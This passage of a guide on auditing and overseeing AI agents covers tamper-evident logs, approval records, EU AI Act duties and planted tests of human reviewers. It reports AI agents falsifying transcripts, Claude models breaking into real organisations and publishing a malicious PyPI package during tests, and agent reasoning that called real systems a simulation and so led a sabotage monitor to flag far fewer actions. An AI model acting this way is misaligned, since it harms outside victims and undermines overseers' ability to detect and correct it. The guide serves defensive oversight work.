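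The second log also exposes deletions from the end of the chain. An intruder who controls the recorder can still alter anything written since the last copy, which is up to five minutes of entries, or about 35 actions in the example pipeline. Copying the hash more often shortens this gap. If the second log holds only hashes, the team can detect an edit but can't restore the original entry. A full second copy solves this but gives thieves another place to find private data.

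A matching chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since the recorder copied their hash, provided nobody controls both logs. It doesn't prove that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If the agent can write to the log, its false entries get valid hashes too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

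The chain doesn't prove that the record is complete either, because an event that never reached the recorder leaves no gap in it. The best check is to compare the record with a source the recorder doesn't control. Once a week, the example team could compare the recorder's list of uploads with GitHub's history, and its list of outside connections with the firewall's. Any upload that appears only in GitHub's history means the recorder has a blind spot.

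### Effects missing from approval records

A truthful, unaltered record can still leave out what a command did. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one example, a coding agent asked for approval to install the software packages for Vite, a web development tool, and the record named the exact command. The installation also ran a script from the project, and files changed in the project folder, but the record covered only the running of a program.

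The researchers sorted effects into six classes: running a program, changing files, changing persistent environment settings, using the network, using a container, and using a tool through the Model Context Protocol. They then compared 111 approval records with what happened in the matching runs, and counted the records that omitted at least one class of effect. They counted three times, each time with more information:

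| Source of the records | Records | Explicit fields only | Plus the command's usual meaning | Plus configuration data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small test projects | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Shared tests run in several agent products | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real public projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

Much of the missing information was therefore available before the run. Anyone who knows package installers expects them to write files. In the two real cases that remained after the second count, an agent called a documentation tool that also used the network. A 123-byte configuration file showed this in advance.

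The researchers chose workflows in which one command sets off others, so 40 of 111 is not an estimate for ordinary commands. The six classes are also very broad. Writing a build file and overwriting a colleague's work both count as changing files, so a record can have no gap by this measure and still omit what the reviewer needed to know. A record that always listed all six classes would never have a gap, but it would be useless to a reviewer.

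Only 8 of the 40 gaps came with evidence that someone had allowed the command. The researchers couldn't fully connect the approval, the exact files and starting state, and the run for any of the 40. The study therefore shows that records omit effects, but it doesn't show that a reviewer approved something harmful as a result. An audit record needs the decision, its time and the fingerprints of the files, because without them even researchers working with their own data couldn't establish what an approval had covered.

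Zhang and colleagues also prove that no policy can make up for the missing information. They compare two projects in which the agent runs the same command, "npm run build". The build script writes a file in both projects, but in the second it then contacts a network address. Their policy allows file changes but forbids network use, so it should allow the first build and refuse the second. If the record contains only the command, the two records are identical.

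Suppose a policy allows this record with probability *p* and otherwise refuses it. It handles the harmless build correctly with probability *p* and the forbidden one with probability 1 − *p*. Since

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1,

the policy can't be certain to get both right. If it allows 90% of such requests, it wrongly refuses 10% of the harmless builds and lets through 90% of the forbidden ones. Adding randomness only shifts errors from one case to the other, and a more intelligent guard has the same problem. So does a human reviewer who sees only the record.

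The proof no longer applies once the policy can see any relevant difference, such as the text of the build script. If the policy can't see one, it has to treat both builds as though they might use the network. It can refuse them, ask for more information or run them without network access.

### Predicting effects before approval

Zhang and colleagues built a program that reads a project's configuration files and scripts to predict a command's effects. They tested it on 18 previously unseen projects, one of which failed during setup. For the other 17, the program predicted the exact set of effects 13 times, compared with 9 when using the command alone. The number of effects missing from the records fell from 10 to 3. Each prediction took a fraction of a second.

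The drawback was the number of approval requests. The policy required another approval whenever the configuration data revealed a further step, an added effect or a warning. This happened in 17 of 18 cases, including 8 of the 9 that the researchers had chosen as harmless or low-risk controls. In 9 of the 17 projects that ran, the policy required approval even though nothing happened beyond what the command alone would suggest. A stricter rule, tried after the fact, required approval in only 7 of the 18 cases. However, it did not require approval in 2 of the 7 cases where the command had an effect that its usual meaning left out.

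If 500 of the example pipeline's 10,000 daily actions were builds and installations, the original policy would add about 470 prompts a day and the stricter one about 190. Either is far more than a reviewer with time for 12 alerts could handle.

Alternatively, the team could store the prediction in the audit record without asking anyone, compare it with the observed effects later, and send an alert if a command used the network unexpectedly. In this test, all three missed effects were file changes, so this rule would have sent no alerts. However, the rule detects network use only after it happens, so it suits builds that have no access to secrets.

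Attackers can also write scripts that are hard to read. A gate based on predicted effects blocked three of five rewritten versions of the network script and wrongly allowed the other two. The audit record should therefore keep predicted effects separate from observed ones.

### Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents

Anthropic had full transcripts of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems for weeks or months before anyone noticed the intrusions. The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic uses to test its models' hacking ability. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

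| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the next three incidents takes place |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models broke out of a test environment |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins a review of its transcripts and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
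| July 27 | Anthropic notifies its testing partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations, though it can't reach one of them |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

Anthropic began looking for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations because of another company's disclosure, and the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI's case had a similar delay. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack began on July 8 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. An internal alert came on July 19,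 and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The first search of Anthropic's records was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 test runs and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The agent missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A team can avoid part of this problem by keeping a numbered list of every run, so investigators can check whether a search covered them all.

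Investigators were able to reconstruct the models' actions in detail from the transcripts. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and soon decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It succeeded after more than a thousand further actions, and fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

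The models' beliefs were much harder to establish. In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, as their written reasoning often indicated. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

The full transcripts let the researchers rerun parts of the incident. When they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real only about 1% of the time. The researchers also added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it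 still went ahead in about 45% of all reruns, as before. It abandoned the original plan only when an added line stated outright that the server was live on the public internet.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured continuing the task. This explanation is better supported than the one in July, but it is still an interpretation. Anthropic was investigating its own product, it relied heavily on AI models to classify the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

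The agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as an investigator. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. A team should therefore store the reasoning separately from the recorded actions and run its monitors both with and without it.

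Even careful investigators misread long records. On September 10, Anthropic corrected its September assessment. It had written that one model broke into several neighbouring systems, but the model had tried several and entered only one. It had also written that PyPI removed the malicious package after about 90 minutes, but PyPI removed it in under an hour.

An outside investigator may need more than the log. METR asks for complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The example team can store transcripts and model versions, but it can't rerun an old case if the vendor has withdrawn the model.

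### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, or as safety components in regulated products. The relevant text is in *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, and *Article 19*, published by activeMind.legal. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name, from deployers, who use it in their work.

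| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

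These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

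The example pipeline is probably not high-risk, since it only edits software. Under the amended law, a system meant only for automation or convenience also does not count as a safety component. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under the high-risk rules, even if it used the same model and tools.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires the system to enable its overseers to remain aware of it. The Act sets no minimum catch rate, and awareness alone may achieve little. In the "Are You Sure?" study, people who saw only a general disclaimer rarely noticed a problem. A provider that adds a paragraph about automation bias to its manual can more credibly claim to have informed reviewers than to have enabled them to oversee the system effectively.

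The EU AI Act's logging duty is fairly general. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the logs must provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. The Act doesn't expressly require a copy of what the reviewer saw or a reason for the decision.

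*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The courts haven't settled this, but recording the reviewer's part is sensible either way. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly recommends stronger evidence of oversight than an organisational chart: a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, a route for escalation and a record of what happened.

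### Secrets, privacy and retention

A detailed audit record is also a valuable target for thieves. Zhang and colleagues warn that approval records can reveal how a project and its systems work. They advise teams to remove secrets before storing the records and to restrict access to them. Claude Code's saved approvals have already exposed secrets.

The recorder can replace each secret with a label and a fingerprint, such as "access token, fingerprint 7c1e". An auditor can then tell whether the same token appeared in two places without seeing the token itself. An ordinary hash is an unsafe fingerprint for short secrets, because a thief could hash every six-digit code in under a second and look for a match. The recorder should instead use a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key stored elsewhere. It should check files for known secrets before masking, or the record will lose the evidence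 of a leak.

The record also contains personal data about reviewers and about outsiders who file bug reports. Knowing when reviewers opened an alert page can help an auditor, but a manager could use the same times to rank staff by speed. Reviewers who expect this may click faster, or leave pages open to look careful. The team should decide in advance who may read the record and for what purpose, and log each time someone reads it.

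How long to keep the record depends on how long failures take to surface. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for planning how long to keep logs, though EU data protection law can require a different period. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, so a team that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it.

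The example team could keep full records for a year whenever an agent contacts the outside world or a reviewer makes a decision. For routine edits inside the project folder, it could keep the short entries for a year and delete the full contents after 30 days. The team should suspend deletion while an investigation is open. Keeping everything would help investigators more, but anyone who stole the records would get years of customers' bug reports instead of a few weeks' worth.

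Deleting old contents would normally break the hash chain, so the recorder can store the contents separately and put only their keyed hash in the chain. After the team deletes the contents, the hash remains and an auditor can still verify the rest. The auditor can also tell that an entry once had contents, so the team should record who deleted them, when and under which rule.

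## Testing whether reviewers catch real failures

To estimate how many unsafe actions reviewers approved without anyone noticing, a team needs cases where it already knows the right answer. An audit record isn't enough, because it shows only what reviewers decided.

The statistics that most tools collect can't replace tests with known unsafe actions, because they don't show whether a reviewer refused the right prompts. Suppose 30 of 1,000 approval prompts are unsafe. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random and catches about one unsafe action. Anthropic reports that same rate for its users.

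Alert counts are ambiguous because they fall when agents behave better or when the guard stops working. A reviewer who responds in ten seconds could be an expert who recognises a familiar false alarm or someone who didn't read the alert.

### Measures of review quality

Four measures say more:

| Measure | Calculation | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Unsafe actions stopped, divided by all unsafe actions | Planted tests |
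| False-alarm rate | Safe actions refused, divided by all safe actions reviewed | Harmless cases that resemble the tests |
| Time to containment | Time from the start of a failure until it can do no more harm | Audit record |
| Share found by outsiders | Failures first reported by someone outside the review process, divided by all known failures | List of incidents |

The team should report the catch rate with the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every unsafe action. Detection time alone isn't enough, as Cline's slow response to the unauthorised release showed, so the team should also report containment time. It should give the slowest case as well as the median, because the median can look good even if one token stayed live for a week.

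The share of known failures that outsiders reported first is useful because the team's own checks missed those failures. If outsiders reported three of ten first, the review process missed at least those three. A low share is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody outside was looking.

### Running planted tests

A planted test is a harmless imitation of a security failure, inserted to see whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic's comparison of testers with auto mode used this method. The example team could run its own programme like this:

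1. **Choose the cases.** Take them from the team's own incidents and from attacks on similar pipelines, and cover every limit the team cares about. Pair each case with a safe one that looks similar. For example, one log contains a token and the other doesn't.
2. **Make them harmless.** Use a fake token that opens nothing and an outside address that the team owns. The gateway should refuse to run the test action even if the reviewer approves it. It should recognise the test by the action's fingerprint, because a hijacked agent could copy an ordinary "test" label onto a real attack.
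3. **Insert them blind.** Someone who doesn't review alerts keeps the list and picks random times, including the ends of long sessions. Reviewers should get different tests, so that they can't warn each other. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of fake phishing emails, split employees into 30 random groups partly for this reason.
4. **Give feedback.** Once the reviewer has decided, the page reveals the test and shows any evidence they missed. This has to happen before they wake a colleague or halt a release. To measure containment, the test can continue until the reviewer cancels the fake token.
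5. **Keep tests out of the incident record.** Store the results separately, and leave them out of alert counts, threshold settings and the rule that pauses an agent after three refusals. The audit log should still mark each one as a test afterwards, or an auditor will find an apparent leak that nobody investigated.

The last step could let someone relabel an embarrassing failure as a test. To prevent this, the person who keeps the list can put a keyed hash of it in the second log before the tests begin. Anything missing from that list is a real event.

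Tests measure different things depending on where the team plants unsafe actions. If the team plants 100 in front of a guard that flags 90% of them, and the reviewer stops half of the flagged actions, the catch rate is 45%. If it plants the same actions directly in the reviewer's queue, the catch rate is 50%. The team needs both kinds of test to find out whether the guard or the reviewer is the bigger problem.

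Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when. Careless tests can damage trust. SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test* (2026) describes a fake email that offered overworked hospital staff an extra day of paid leave. Those who clicked failed the test. After the nurses' union complained, the interim chief executive admitted that the exercise had "missed a mark".

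### How many tests a team needs

A handful of tests gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* tests, a standard 95% interval for the true catch rate (the Wilson interval) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Tests caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
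| 14 of 100 | 14% | 9% to 22% |
| 143 of 1,053 (Anthropic's testers) | 13.6% | 12% to 16% |

Ten tests can reveal very poor review, but showing that review is excellent can take hundreds. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 14% has less than a 1% chance of catching five or more of ten tests. If reviewers miss each test with probability *m*, the chance that they miss none of *n* tests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 tests, that chance is about 5%, so a run of 300 without a miss puts the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At one test per working day, this would take more than a year.

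Improvements also take time to confirm. Suppose a new alert design raises the catch rate from 50% to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the team needs about 93 tests before it and 93 after, which takes roughly nine months at one test per working day. A smaller team may do better with a short trial that uses several reviewers and many tests, though reviewers may be more attentive than usual during a trial.

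These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble the failures the team worries about. Ten copies of the same leaked-token test reveal much less than ten different cases. A pooled average can also hide a reviewer who misses nearly everything.

### Why easy tests mislead

Many companies send their own employees fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. This is the largest body of experience with planted tests, and it shows that results depend strongly on the test used. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on 19,789 employees of a US healthcare organisation who received fake emails over eight months. The link in a message about an Outlook password was clicked by 1.8% of recipients, while 30.8% clicked one about vacation policy.

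A company that tested staff with the vacation email in January and the password email in December would see failures fall by 94%, even if nobody had learned anything. An AI team can mislead itself in the same way if it tests reviewers with commands that delete an entire disk, because reviewers who catch those may still miss an attack that copies a token into an ordinary log. People in the "Are You Sure?" study also noticed some simulated attacks far more often than others.

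Passing earlier tests was also weak evidence that an employee would pass later ones. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end. An attacker who can keep trying different approaches needs only one to work.

To compare results over time, the team can keep a fixed set of reference cases and give each reviewer a different random selection. It also needs new cases, written by someone who hasn't seen the existing tests, to test whether reviewers can handle an unfamiliar attack. The team should score the reference cases and the new cases separately, because a rising combined average could mean only that reviewers have learned the old cases.

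### Do planted tests also train people?

Trials of phishing training have mostly had discouraging results. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. Across ten phishing emails, the trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference in failure rate between the easiest and hardest emails was 17 times as large.

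More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click a phishing link later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Two other large studies also found little benefit from anti-phishing training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training employees after they clicked on a phishing email didn't help and could make them more susceptible. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with 12,511 people at a financial technology company, grading the emails' difficulty on a scale from the US standards agency NIST.

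Vendors report much larger effects. Davison (2026), in *Security awareness training can curb phishing*, describes research by KnowBe4 in which susceptibility in African organisations fell by 79% after a year. KnowBe4 has data from 42 million simulations worldwide, but it also sells the training. We can't conclude from a fall over time that training caused it unless an untrained group received the same emails.

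There is a more modest case for phishing tests. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) attributes their benefit to the periodic reminder of the threat, since employees rarely read the lesson. Lain and colleagues also found that employees' reports made it possible to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable amount of extra work. An AI team could likewise give everyone a simple way to report strange agent behaviour and count those reports in its tests. In *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, Townsend (2026) draws on 2.47 million simulated attacks and similarly recommends measuring reports and leaked credentials as well as clicks.

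Feedback can also backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. But the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because nothing bad had happened.

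The effect was stronger when the next email used similar persuasion tactics. It largely disappeared when the lesson explained how the email had played on emotions or mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious messages. Marking up the clues in the email made it slightly worse. The university didn't assign these lessons at random, so the comparison is less reliable than the trials. Still, feedback to the team lead could list the missed clues and end with an action, such as "search the log before you approve a post".

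Unlike employees reading email, reviewers are there to check, and they may pay more attention to feedback. Even so, a team should use planted tests mainly to measure how well reviewers catch failures, and expect larger gains from fixing the problems the tests reveal than from the tests themselves.

### Why people miss rare failures

People are much more likely to miss something they rarely see. In the best-known experiment, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, so expertise doesn't remove it.

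In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss targets more often when they are rare. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects didn't change consistently. The shifts were larger in small studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but their direction was very consistent.

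The effect may be another reason to prefer the example team's selective guard. About 8% of the sensitive guard's alerts are real, which is within the range these researchers counted as rare, compared with 41% of the selective guard's. The problem is worst for someone who reads a random sample of the actions that the guard allowed, because almost all of them are safe. But reviewing alerts differs from searching an image, and nobody knows how large the effect is for people reviewing AI agents' actions.

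Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people detect rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and participants received feedback. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Among 1,000 images, 2% of which contained targets, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained targets. Participants no longer missed a larger share of targets when they were rare, but they raised more false alarms. Other research suggests that the benefit fades within a few dozen images.

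Tests can also be scattered among the real cases. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback to 250 ordinary trials helped students find more of the real targets without increasing false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter.

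By analogy, a team that plants only leaked tokens might make its lead better at spotting them but not at noticing dangerous permission changes. The students also saw twice as many planted targets as real ones. At that ratio, the selective guard's 7 real alerts a day would require 14 tests, increasing the lead's queue from 17 to 31. One test a day may be too few to improve the lead's performance, though it is enough to measure it.

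Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the rare-target effect, probably because it repeatedly confirmed that nothing was there. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, feedback given only on planted targets improved accuracy. The team can therefore reveal each unsafe test immediately but hold the results for safe cases until a monthly summary.

Chen and Howe compared planted targets with having two people check every image, at the same total workload. In their more realistic experiment, planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, without clearly improving people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. They advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 main observers. Double checking is also limited because the second searcher tends to miss the same targets as the first.

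### Fake threats in airport scanners

Airports have used planted tests at a large scale for years. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener must report it and then immediately learns that it was fake. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these images must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work.

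Some evidence suggests that the system helps. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports that had adopted it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data in the United States are secret.

The fake images are often unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but 8% of images of bags.

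Screeners at that airport found 88% of the projected threats. If they caught all the unrealistic images, they caught about 82% of the others, so the published score could be several points too high. A more serious danger is that screeners learn to look for image flaws instead of weapons.

### When reviewers learn to spot the tests

Reviewers of AI agents could learn similar shortcuts if every test came from the same account, used the same fake token or arrived at the same time of day. A reviewer could then score 95% on the tests by recognising these patterns and still miss most real failures.

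Two checks can show whether test scores reflect how well reviewers catch real failures. First, the team can occasionally ask reviewers whether they think an alert, real or planted, was a test before showing them the answer. If reviewers can usually tell, the tests need to be more realistic. Second, the team can have another person carefully recheck a random sample of approved actions. If reviewers catch 90% of tests but only half of the real failures in the sample, the test score is misleading. Real failures are rare, so this comparison may take months.

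Frequent tests can also make people respond more slowly to real alerts. If a real top-level alert arrives once a month and the team plants one every week, about four in five will be tests, and someone woken at three in the morning could reasonably assume it's another drill. Top-level tests should therefore be infrequent, perhaps once a quarter, with most tests at lower levels where real alerts are common. A quarterly test can reveal a broken phone number but gives almost no information about the catch rate.

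### Signs of weakening oversight

Planted tests arrive too slowly to show that a reviewer has become careless this week. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for earlier signs and changing how teams organise the work. It reports no experiments of its own, and the evidence for its proposals varies:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise for complex actions | Draws on studies of other AI-assisted decisions |
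| Watch for reviewers who disagree with the agent less often | Draws on research into medical alerts |
| Watch for reviewers who stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise | New proposal, not yet tested |
| Plant errors, and respond to misses with a break, rotation or retraining | Laboratory and airport research supports planted targets, but not this response for reviewers of AI agents |
| Rotate reviewers between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Draws on earlier research into monitoring automation |
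| Separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval | Rests on an argument about incentives |

The warning signs are ambiguous on their own. If the lead's median review time drops from four minutes to one, the alerts may have become clearer, so the team should run extra planted tests before drawing conclusions. The paper also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start changing how they work to improve the measure.

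Two people on the example team could alternate weeks as reviewer, which would give each the kind of break that seemed to help in the app-store experiment. Both would need to know the system well enough to judge an alert, and they would need a written handover so that they don't mistake an attack spanning both weeks for two small glitches.

Role separation addresses a different problem: the lead has promised a release, so refusing an action may delay the lead's own project. Someone from another team has less reason to approve, but may not know whether a colleague still needs a database. For the few actions that can't be undone, the lead could explain the context and the outside reviewer could decide. Using two people for every alert would take a lot of staff time and, judging by the research on double checking, might add less than expected.

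### A checklist for poor results

A missed test should lead to a repair, and the reviewer is often not the part that needs it. The team can follow a failed test from the guard to the final response and stop at the first step that went wrong:

| Poor result | Part to examine | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe action produces no alert | Guard or recorder | Add a rule for that action, and check that the recorder covers the tool |
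| The guard raises an alert, but it never arrives | Delivery | Look for gaps in the alert numbers, and test the route to the on-call phone |
| The alert arrives, but nobody opens it in time | Form and staffing | Phone someone, with a second person as backup |
| The reviewer opens it and approves the unsafe action | Content | Show the limit, the source and the observed effect together |
| The reviewer catches simple cases but misses those that depend on earlier steps | Content and training | Link the relevant steps, and practise with different cases |
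| The catch rate falls as alerts accumulate | Number of alerts | Correct the noisiest rule, lower the daily budget or rotate reviewers |
| The reviewer refuses many safe actions | Missing context or unclear rules | Add the missing facts, and have colleagues label the same cases to see whether they agree |
| The reviewer decides correctly, but containment is slow | Permissions | Let the reviewer stop the agent and cancel the token directly |
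| Reviewers catch tests but miss real failures | Test design | Remove the clues that give tests away, and add new kinds of failure |
| Outsiders find failures first | Coverage | Compare the record with outside logs, and turn each missed failure into a test |
| Nobody can establish why a test failed | Audit record | Save the page the reviewer saw, the decision and what ran |
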